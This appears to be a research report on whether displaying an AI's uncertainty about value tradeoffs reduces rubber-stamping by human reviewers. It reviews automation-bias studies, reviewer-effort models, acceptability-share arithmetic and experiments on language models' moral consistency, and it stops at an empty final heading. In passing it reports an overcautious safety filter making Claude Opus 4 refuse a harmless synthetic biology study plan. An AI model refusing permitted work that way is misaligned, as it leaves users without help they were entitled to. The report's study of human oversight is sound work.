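# Does showing an AI's uncertainty about value tradeoffs reduce rubber-stamping by human reviewers?

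## What rubber-stamping is and how to measure it

In many kinds of high-stakes work, an AI system recommends a decision and a human reviewer must approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist reads a brain scan on which software has marked a possible abnormality, a hiring manager considers candidates whom software has scored, and a programmer confirms or refuses a command that a coding agent is about to run. Organisations keep reviewers partly because AI systems make mistakes, and partly because many decisions trade one goal against another and someone has to be accountable for the choice.

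Human review protects nobody if the reviewer approves everything out of habit. Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without the checking or weighing that could have led to a different decision. Whether an approval is a rubber stamp depends on what the reviewer did before giving it, regardless of whether it turns out to be right.

*Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated hiring by the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, gives the everyday example of a manager whose software labels each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads the green candidates properly and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. Such scores also contain value judgements, because the recruiter has set weights for traits such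 as adaptability and resourcefulness, and a manager who accepts a score without reviewing it accepts those weights too.

One proposed remedy is to show reviewers that dependence. For example, the manager could see that a red candidate would turn green if resourcefulness counted for slightly more. This is meant to make reviewers check more and judge better. Most of the relevant experiments test two related displays, confidence levels and competing options. They mostly use tasks that have a right answer, so it is unclear how far any of their results apply to disagreements about values.

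### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking out and weighing evidence oneself. Early work on it comes from aviation. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised cockpits through flight scenarios in which they could make two kinds of error. In an omission error, the pilot misses a problem because the automation failed to flag it. In a commission error, the pilot follows an automated instruction that is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, found complacency about automation in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. The term has since entered law through the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, human overseers of high-risk systems should be able to stay aware of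 automation bias.

Automation bias is a disposition, whereas rubber-stamping is an act, so a busy reviewer can rubber-stamp without having much automation bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines two related outcomes: overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Applying either definition requires knowing the right answer, which is a problem when the question is about values.

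### Facts and values in a single scan

Software has marked a spot on a scan of the brain's arteries that might be an aneurysm (a bulge in the vessel wall that can rupture and cause a severe bleed) or a harmless loop in the vessel. Doubt about which it is counts as factual uncertainty, which is doubt about what is true or what will happen. A sharper image or a more experienced colleague could reduce it.

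Suppose two radiologists agree on the facts, including a 10% chance of an aneurysm. One orders an invasive examination, in which a catheter carries dye into the arteries, because missing an aneurysm could be catastrophic. The other recommends a repeat MRI, because nine in ten such patients would face the catheter's risks without having an aneurysm. Their disagreement is an example of value uncertainty, which is doubt about how much each competing goal should count. These goals are called objectives, and the number representing how much an objective counts is its weight. Software can calculate how much a recommendation depends on the weights, but nobody can determine what the weights should be from a better image.

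*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports comments from nine radiologists who had used a commercial aneurysm detector. They overwhelmingly agreed that catching every aneurysm mattered more than avoiding false alarms. Their feedback also included concern that false alarms could lead healthy people to undergo invasive procedures, which can cause complications. A detector's alarm threshold sets a balance between missed aneurysms and false alarms, but a marked spot on a screen doesn't show the radiologist what that balance is.

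### Why approving can be the reasonable thing to do

It is tempting to treat rubber-stamping as laziness. Often it is closer to arithmetic. A reviewer who attends only to personal costs and benefits will check a recommendation if

(chance of error) × (chance that checking finds it) × (personal cost of a missed error) > cost of checking.

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check finds 80% of errors, a missed error causes the reviewer 50 units of trouble, and a check takes 5 units of time and effort. On average, a check saves the reviewer 0.02 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.8 units of trouble. That is less than a sixth of the effort it takes, so the reviewer does not check. The reviewer would start checking only if the error rate rose above 12.5% or a missed error caused them more than 312.5 units of trouble.

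A reviewer can have much less at stake personally than the patient does. If the same miss harms the patient by 5,000 units, a check is worth 80 units to the patient and 0.8 to the reviewer. Personal consequences can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the AI. Two of the radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up a spot the AI had marked, even when they doubted that anything was there.

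Under this rule, a display might help without changing the reviewers themselves. Suppose the screen could mark the 10% of cases with a 15% chance of error, leaving an error rate of about 0.6% in the rest. Checking a marked case would then be worth 0.15 × 0.8 × 50 = 6, just above the cost of 5, and the reviewer could keep ignoring the others. This is the argument for showing factual uncertainty, provided the marks are accurate.

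The case is weaker for value uncertainty. "Chance of error" here has to mean the chance that the reviewer would choose something else after weighing the objectives. A display can raise that chance, but the reviewer may face almost no personal consequences for skipping the weighing, since nobody can later prove that the choice was wrong. A reviewer could see clearly that a recommendation depends on a debatable weight and still have no selfish reason to spend five minutes on it.

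Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formal version of the effort argument. In their model the reviewer either accepts the AI's answer or works the problem out alone. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working alone costs effort λ. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the human would be. Accepting is then worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β on average, and working alone is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. Comparing the two, a rational reviewer accepts whenever

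P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

The last term is how much accuracy the reviewer will give up to save effort. With λ = 1 and γ + β = 10, it is 0.1, so a reviewer who would be right 85% of the time maximizes their own payoff by accepting the answers of an AI that is right only 75% of the time. The reviewer in the model knows both probabilities exactly, so this isn't due to misplaced trust. The term shrinks as the stakes grow and reaches zero only when effort is no burden to the reviewer.

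One way to cancel this discount is to pay reviewers a bonus θ for answers that are both independent and right. The discount vanishes at θ = λ/P_H. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 people recruited online, in three groups of 60. Each participant had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs and saw the AI's answer with a four-level confidence label. The first group earned 6 pence per right answer, however they reached it. The second earned 3 pence plus a fixed 3-pence bonus for solving the image alone. The third earned 3 pence plus a 6-pence bonus that applied only where the AI's confidence was low.

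The bonuses greatly reduced how often participants accepted the AI's answer without attempting the problem, from 50.5% of images with no bonus to 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. But some participants only appeared to work independently. In the fixed-bonus group, 45.4% of behaviour fitted a pattern in which people chose to "solve" the image and then submitted the AI's answer anyway, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Several participants said they were doing this for the extra payment.

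Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. On images where people tend to beat the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues put the standardised size of that difference at 0.25, and of the overall gain at 0.09. With 60 people in a group, differences that small would normally be hard to tell from chance, and the very low p-values in the paper seem to come from the way it weights observations. The fall in reliance is far too large for this concern to apply. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people accept the AI's answers because checking them takes effort, but it is much weaker evidence on whether extra effort produces better decisions.

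### How big the problem is

The most often quoted figures come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings, which helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

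| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the veterans, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, lost nearly half their accuracy. There were only five veterans, compared with eleven readers in each of the other groups, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

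These numbers probably overstate what happens in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The study also measures overreliance, which is not quite the same as rubber-stamping. It would count a radiologist who studied the image and let the AI's suggestion decide a close call the same way as one who never looked at the image.

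Later work with real software suggests a similar but smaller effect. In the aneurysm study, Kim and colleagues had each of nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without the detector, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans carried at least one false alarm. Without the detector, the three least experienced readers rated 19 of 30 spots that the software had falsely marked as certainly normal. With it, they gave that rating to 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly normal both times. But the detector also raised the share of aneurysms found across all readers from 88% to 97%, which is a reason not to simply ignore the AI.

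Reviewers can also miss problems that the software fails to flag, the same kind of omission error that pilots make. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service reviewed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% with the AI. Training does not always protect reviewers from AI errors. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training reduced the harm.

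The largest experiment here took place outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse-gas tables. Each worker saw ten tables and could accept the AI's figure or mark it as incorrect. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers scored workers' answers on the remaining seven, four of which contained a planted error.

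Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. As the effort rule predicts, this small extra effort led them to mark fewer figures and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68%, against 66% for workers who only had to click, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers had no detectable effect. Holstein and colleagues, by contrast, paid a bonus for each independent right answer rather than offering a small chance of a prize. A run of bad suggestions at the start did not make workers more suspicious either.

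Attitudes to AI mattered more. Workers who had expressed a favourable view of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier missed more errors and were less accurate overall than the sceptics, although fewer than half of the participants had taken that survey. Detection also varied widely by type of error. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. The last result is the most relevant to value uncertainty, because noticing that a recommendation rests on a doubtful weight is much more like applying a rule one has to understand than like spotting two swapped digits. The comparison is only an analogy, since the emissions task did not involve values, but it offers little support for the idea that reviewers would notice a contestable weight unprompted.

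Reviewers of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, instead face a series of small permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent gradually stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which one request in each session was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused that command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

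Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in making human review look bad. The testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so their mistakes had few personal consequences. Still, 13.6% is very low, and the decline over a session is what we would expect if each harmless request made people less wary.

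According to the same source, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work. A plan raises the question of what the user wants, and people evidently have opinions about that. This hints that the same people who click through one kind of request will engage with another. The evidence is weak, though, because plans are fewer and longer than permission requests, and rejecting one may just be the quickest way to ask for a revision.

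### Why the agreement rate is a poor measure

An approval rate of 97% shows very little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were harmless. The planted command makes the finding informative because it is a seeded case, a test case with a known flaw placed among the ordinary ones to see whether reviewers notice.

Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewers A and B each reject 10, so each agrees with the AI 90% of the time. A catches one of the errors, and B catches nine. The last column shows a third reviewer, who approves everything.

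| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 90 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 18 | 2 | 10 |

Reviewer A does no better than someone who rejects every tenth recommendation without reading it, and leaves more wrong decisions than there would have been with no reviewer. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate could not tell A from B. Accuracy alone can also mislead, since the colleague who approves everything is right 90% of the time. Measuring what a reviewer contributes requires both the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches (error detection) and the share of right ones the reviewer rejects (underreliance). The wrong recommendations that the reviewer misses are overreliance.

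Raees and Papangelis make much the same argument, and they excluded from their review experiments that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Twenty of the 22 remaining experiments used novices, so they provide only limited evidence about radiologists or pilots.

Time on task can be measured without an answer key, but it is an unreliable sign of rubber-stamping. The emissions workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, radiologists took 136 seconds per scan with the AI instead of 179, and found more aneurysms.

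### Measuring deference when no answer is wrong

When the uncertainty is about values, there may be no errors to count, because both the invasive examination and the repeat MRI can be defensible for the same patient. An experimenter can still test whether the reviewer's choice depends on which of the two the AI recommended.

In a swap test, matched groups of reviewers see the same case with opposite recommendations. Suppose that 60% of radiologists would choose the invasive examination on their own. If the recommendation has no influence, 60% of the first group will approve "examine" and 40% of the second will approve "repeat the MRI", so the two approval rates add up to 100%. If everybody defers, both rates are 100% and the sum is 200%. Real results should fall between these. For example, approval rates of 85% and 75% add up to 160%, and the 60 points above 100 are the share of decisions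 that depended on which recommendation reviewers saw. High approval of both recommendations therefore indicates deference. Similar rates alone do not, because reviewers who are evenly split and independent would approve each option half the time.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues ran something close to a swap test in hiring. They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI systems that had race-based preferences. Participants who received no suggestions showed little bias, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a severely biased system, participants' choices matched its picks around 90% of the time. That agreement rate would normally be ambiguous, but comparing it with the choices people made unaided reveals the system's influence.

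A swap test measures the AI's influence on reviewers, which can come from persuasion as well as from deference. A reviewer who reads the AI's reasons, finds them good and changes course has not rubber-stamped anything. Varying the reasons along with the recommendation helps to separate the two, and experiments on moral advice have begun to do this, with mixed results. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people considered whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and the chatbot's advice moved their judgements even when it came without an argument, which looks like deference. But *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that unexplained AI recommendations had less effect on moral judgements than recommendations with reasons, whose influence was similar to that of human social pressure. A swap test also misses reviewers who neither defer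 to the AI nor weigh the tradeoff, such as a radiologist who orders the invasive examination for every patient.

Advice doesn't always change people's decisions on questions of value, either. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants in which decision-makers chose how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. These decision-makers had a real stake in the outcome and had to choose an amount themselves, whereas a reviewer usually has no such stake and only has to approve someone else's decision.

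## How an AI's uncertainty about a value tradeoff is computed

Before software can show that a recommendation depends on a debatable weight, it has to calculate how much the recommendation depends on it. When the options have explicit scores, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Language models usually make recommendations without giving scores or weights, so researchers have to estimate how settled a recommendation is from how the model answers.

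### From scores to a switching weight

Suppose a hospital's software scores two treatments from 0 to 1 on two objectives, survival and quality of life. Treatment A scores 0.8 on survival and 0.4 on quality of life, while B scores 0.6 and 0.7. Each treatment is better on one objective, so the scores alone don't determine which treatment to choose.

The usual next step is a weighted sum, in which the software multiplies each score by the weight of its objective and adds up the results. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, write it as

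U(a) = w₁·g₁(a) + w₂·g₂(a) + … + wₙ·gₙ(a),

where gᵢ(a) is the score of option a on objective i, and the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With only two objectives, choosing a survival weight w fixes the other weight at 1 − w. The totals are then

A: 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w

B: 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.1w

A has the higher total whenever w is above 0.6, which is the switching weight, the weight at which the top-ranked option changes. At 0.6, A's lead of 0.2 on survival counts as much as B's lead of 0.3 on quality of life, since 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3. Software that uses a survival weight of 0.65 will recommend A. A reviewer who would give survival a weight of 0.55 has a reason to reject that recommendation even if they agree with the software on the facts.

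A weight such as "survival counts for 65%" is almost useless to a reviewer who doesn't know what a point on each scale is worth. Suppose a full point on the survival scale stands for ten extra years of life, so that A's lead is two years. If the hospital redefined a full point as 20 years, the same two years would become a lead of 0.1 and the switching weight would rise to 0.75, even though the treatments and everyone's values stayed the same.

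*A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis* describes a proposal to combine a drug's benefits and risks into one score in this linear way. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* compared the weight-loss drug rimonabant with a placebo, using weights from a basic website survey of the research team's own members. Small adjustments to the weights changed which came out ahead. The survey was only meant to demonstrate the technique, but a reviewer who saw only the winner would not have known how easily the result could change.

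### From a range of weights to an acceptability share

People who can't defend one exact weight can often rule some out. Arcidiacono and colleagues describe an indirect way to do this, in which decision-makers compare pairs of options and each answer limits the possible weights. For example, suppose the hospital's ethics committee prefers a treatment that scores 0.7 on survival and 0.5 on quality of life to one that scores 0.6 on both. That preference implies a survival weight above 0.5. If the committee also prefers a treatment scoring 0.5 and 0.9 to one scoring 0.6 and 0, the survival weight must be below 0.9, which leaves a range of 0.5 to 0.9.

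The standard method for using such a range is stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed it for groups of decision-makers who may not want to state their preferences at all. For each option, the method finds the weights that would make it the best, rather than starting from the weights and calculating the best option. The fraction of the permitted weights under which an option ranks first is its "acceptability index", which this report calls the acceptability share. A beats B for weights from 0.6 to 0.9, which is 0.3 of a range 0.4 wide. If the weights are spread evenly, A's share is 75% and B's is 25%.

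With many objectives, the permitted weights form a region that is hard to measure directly, so the software samples from it. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes a version in which the software repeatedly draws a set of weights at random from this region and ranks the options each time. An option's share is the fraction of draws in which it comes first.

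Another SMAA output is the central weight vector, which is the average of the weights that put an option first. Here the average weight on survival is 0.75 for A and 0.55 for B. These weights may help a reviewer more than the percentage does, because the reviewer can compare them with the patient's own priorities.

The other output, the confidence factor, measures factual uncertainty. It is the probability that an option ranks first at its central weights, given that the scores may be wrong. Suppose researchers know only that A's survival score is between 0.65 and 0.95. At a survival weight near 0.75, A beats B as long as that score is above roughly 0.7, so the confidence factor is a little over 80%. The software should report the confidence factor separately from the share. If it averaged over the uncertain survival score as well as the weights, A's share would fall from 75% to about 69%,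 and a reviewer could not tell which kind of uncertainty had lowered it.

Now add a third treatment, C, which scores 0.72 on survival and 0.58 on quality of life. Its total is 0.58 + 0.14w. C beats B at every survival weight above 0.5 and beats A at every weight below about 0.69. A's share therefore falls to about 52%, C takes about 48%, and B is left with none. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, extended the method so that it can count every rank:

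| | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| B | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| C | 48% | 52% | 0% |

A ranks first under slightly more of the permitted weights than C does. But A is the worst of the three treatments under a quarter of the weights and C is never the worst, so a cautious reviewer might well prefer C.

### Why 75% was never the probability that A is right

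A share of 75% looks like a confidence level, and a hurried reviewer could easily read it as one. But it is only the length of one stretch of weights divided by the length of another, and somebody had to decide where the longer stretch began and ended. Somebody also had to decide how the weights were spread along it. As Arcidiacono and colleagues point out, the results depend on that assumed distribution, and analysts often choose an even one when they have no information about preferences. Here is A's share against B under four assumptions:

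| Assumption about the weights | A's share |
|---|---|
| Survival weight spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 | 75% |
| Survival weight spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 40% |
| Survival weight from 0.5 to 0.9, with 0.5 counting most and the rest fading steadily to nothing at 0.9 | 56% |
| Ratio of the survival weight to the quality-of-life weight spread evenly from 1:1 to 9:1 | 94% |

"Spread evenly" is not a neutral choice, because the result depends on whether the analyst uses ratios or percentages. Spreading evenly over ratios from 1:1 to 9:1 gives 94%, while spreading evenly over weights from 0.5 to 0.9 gives 75%, even though both ranges cover the same weights and the treatments and their scores are unchanged.

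The share would be the probability that A is right only if there were a correct weight and the assumed spread matched how likely each weight was to be the correct one. Some philosophers would accept that a correct weight exists. But a hospital that spreads the weights evenly because it has no better idea has done nothing to ensure that the spread matches those probabilities.

A share also depends on which options are on the list. Adding C cut A's share from 75% to 52% because C is now the best option under some of the weights that had favoured A. A still beats B under 75% of the permitted weights, but a reviewer who saw the share drop might conclude that the case for A over B had weakened. The *pairwise winning index*, which Arcidiacono and colleagues define as the probability that one option beats another, avoids this confusion because it stays at 75% for A over B.

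The share also doesn't reflect how much worse a wrong choice would be. Within the permitted range, picking A when B is better loses at most 0.05 points, while picking B when A is better can lose up to 0.15. Two recommendations can have the same share even if one is nearly tied with its alternative under all the permitted weights and the other would be a serious mistake under some of them.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

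In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can usually make up for a loss on another, but gains elsewhere don't make up for violating a right. Suppose treatment D scores 0.95 on survival and 0.6 on quality of life, but the patient has refused it. D ranks first under every permitted weight, so its share is 100%. Adding consent as a third objective would not solve this, because a large enough gain in survival could still outweigh it. Options that violate a hard limit, such as a patient's refusal, have to be removed before scoring.

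Weighted sums can also keep a reasonable compromise from ever ranking first. Suppose we replace C with a slightly weaker treatment, E, which scores 0.69 for survival and 0.54 for quality of life. E beats A only when the survival weight is below 0.56 and beats B only when the weight is above 0.64, so E never ranks first and its share is zero. But a doctor who required at least 0.65 for survival and 0.5 for quality of life would choose E, because A and B each fail one of those requirements. A reviewer would therefore be wrong to take a share of zero to mean that no reasonable person would choose the treatment.

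Real people reason with such requirements. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024 about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and made three choices, each between two patients. Ten used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others thought that dependents mattered only if they were young, which makes the weight on one feature depend on another. Some used features that seemed unfair to count, such as obesity with a genetic cause, only as tie-breakers, if at all.

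Many of the same people still said that assigning weights was the strategy closest to their own. When asked for the weights, they could say which features mattered more but not by how much. A range of permitted weights suits such people better than a single number, as long as the software also applies their limits and cut-offs.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A share of 75% can arise in several situations that call for different responses. Sometimes nobody with the authority to set the weights has done so, and a developer may have entered 0.65 only because the formula needed a number. The reviewer then has to make a policy decision one case at a time, and it would be better to send the question to whoever is responsible for the policy.

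In other cases the stakeholders have made up their minds and disagree. Suppose 60% of a hospital's patients would give survival a weight of 0.55 and 40% would give it 0.9. The average is 0.69, so software that uses the average recommends A, even though most of the patients would choose B. More deliberation may not resolve a disagreement like this. The reviewer needs to know who holds which view, and above all what this particular patient thinks.

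Uncertainty can also come from the system itself, if it weighs the same objectives differently from one day to the next. A reviewer who mistakes this instability for a moral dilemma will spend time deliberating about a software fault.

People are inconsistent too, which makes it harder to say which judgements the software should match. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds, while explaining their reasons, about whether a feature was relevant, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life.

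*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change their answers in a much larger survey. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. In each session they made 60 choices between two hypothetical kidney patients who differed on up to eight features, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more tradeoffs. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and found that some participants came to rely more heavily on their favourite feature, while others substantially changed how much weight they gave different features.

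The survey acknowledges that choices alone make it hard to tell whether someone has reconsidered or is just tired. Both studies also used laypeople and invented patients, so transplant doctors may be more consistent. Still, a person whose survival weight drifts between 0.55 and 0.65 will sometimes choose A and sometimes B in the example above. An estimate from one sitting would give that person a single weight and would not show the drift.

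### Estimating it for language models

A language model that recommends a patient for a kidney has no visible weights for a reviewer to vary. The simplest substitute is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with everyday conflicts that people had posted on Reddit in early 2025. They gave four models a choice of five verdicts about who was at fault, collected 15 answers per conflict for a sample of 200, and summarised the spread as a normalised entropy:

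NE = −(1/log K) · Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the fraction of answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread equally over all five verdicts. A single dissenting answer out of 15 gives about 0.15. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157, so even the less consistent model mostly repeated itself.

Models also tend to give the same answer each time they are asked a life-and-death question. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study. Each of the 14 questions was a choice between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and each model answered the full set 60 times. Among the people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority's choice. Among eight models from 2024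 and 2025, the corresponding figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Dickerson and colleagues compare each model with a population rather than with one person because a single deployed model may answer the same question for a great many people. One could object that a person with firm views would also give the same answer 60 times. Their next experiment is less open to this objection because it added the option of flipping a coin, which lets an individual express indecision directly. People chose the coin flip far more often than any of the models did, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most among the models. Changing the option's wording to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference to a few models, but indecision remained rare.

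Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a panel of US physicians on 50 clinical dilemmas. The models often acknowledged values on both sides, then made highly consistent choices across repeated queries, even on cases that sharply divided the physicians. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested four models on dilemmas such as whether to save many people or few, with 100 runs in each of 576 settings. In 52% of the settings, all 100 answers were the same.

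A repeated answer is weak evidence that the underlying tradeoff is clear. A model that always applies a survival weight of 0.61 would recommend A over B in 100 runs out of 100, even if the slightest change in that weight would reverse the recommendation. Repeated sampling measures how consistently the model applies its weights, but a reviewer needs to know how close those weights are to the switching point. The spread of answers also depends on "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, and these experiments used different temperatures. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation for models that reason at length before answering. According to *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), every extra sample requires another full chain of reasoning, and it is unclear how much each one adds.

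Rewording the question reveals instability that repetition misses. Across their full set of 2,939 conflicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what chance variation would produce. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. On a set of 100 unedited stories, they moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which sets up the model's task in advance, without changing their wording. This changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent model under repetition, with only about 4% of its verdicts varying between identical runs.

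Repetition was somewhat useful in that study, because conflicts that produced more varied answers were also roughly twice as likely to flip after an edit. But low variation was little assurance that an answer would stay the same when the format changed. Models that reason at length also changed their answers, with an overall flip rate of 19.4%.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report even more instability in three small open models. They asked each model three variants of the same moral scenario from the standpoint of one ethical theory, translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions. In the worst case, 78% of the comparisons contained a contradiction. These models are far weaker than the leading ones, and each gave only three answers per scenario. The variants also brought out slightly different moral tensions, so some of the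 differences may have been justified. Experiments that reword scenarios generally have this problem, because the experimenter has to decide which changes are irrelevant, such as a change in the weather, and which may justify a different answer, such as a change in emphasis.

A third approach is to compare different models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used it in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to look for gaps in model specifications, the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user who is about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Doing as the user asks conflicts with giving the business sound advice.

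Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. For example, if six answers scored 1 on a value and six scored 5, the standard deviation would be 2, above the threshold of 1.5 that the team used to identify contested cases. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

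Disagreement among models was a useful sign that nobody had settled the tradeoff. Three AI judges assessed whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. They found fault with all five answers for 0.7% of requests where the models disagreed little, and for 9.7% where they disagreed most. Some of these requests exposed principles that contradicted each other, such as assuming the user's good intentions and avoiding potentially harmful information.

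However, disagreement between models is a noisy signal. Pairs of judges reached the same conclusion only 68% to 77% of the time. Some disagreements also didn't reflect deep value conflicts. For instance, an overcautious safety filter made Claude Opus 4 refuse a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan. Agreement can mislead too. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so a display based on disagreement between models would have shown no conflict, even though the specification also told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

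It may be better to recover something like weights from a model's choices and then calculate the switching weight as before. Chandak and colleagues estimate value priorities from choices in this spirit, and Keswani and colleagues did something similar for the people in their survey. They fitted

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = Σ β_F · (A_F − B_F),

where P(A) is the probability that a person chooses patient A, A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on feature F, and β_F is the weight that the person's choices imply. The closer the sum is to zero, the closer the case is to that person's switching point. Unlike a count of repeated answers, this could reveal that a perfectly consistent recommendation was nearly a tie.

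This approach can mislead because some models don't seem to trade features off at all. In a separate comparison of eight patient profiles, Dickerson and colleagues found that both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. People also tended to favour the young, but could prefer an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had a serious illness. If a model follows such a rigid rule, no realistic change in a patient's health would switch its recommendation, so the recommendation would appear very secure in the cases where many people see a hard choice.

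### What calibration could mean without an agreed answer

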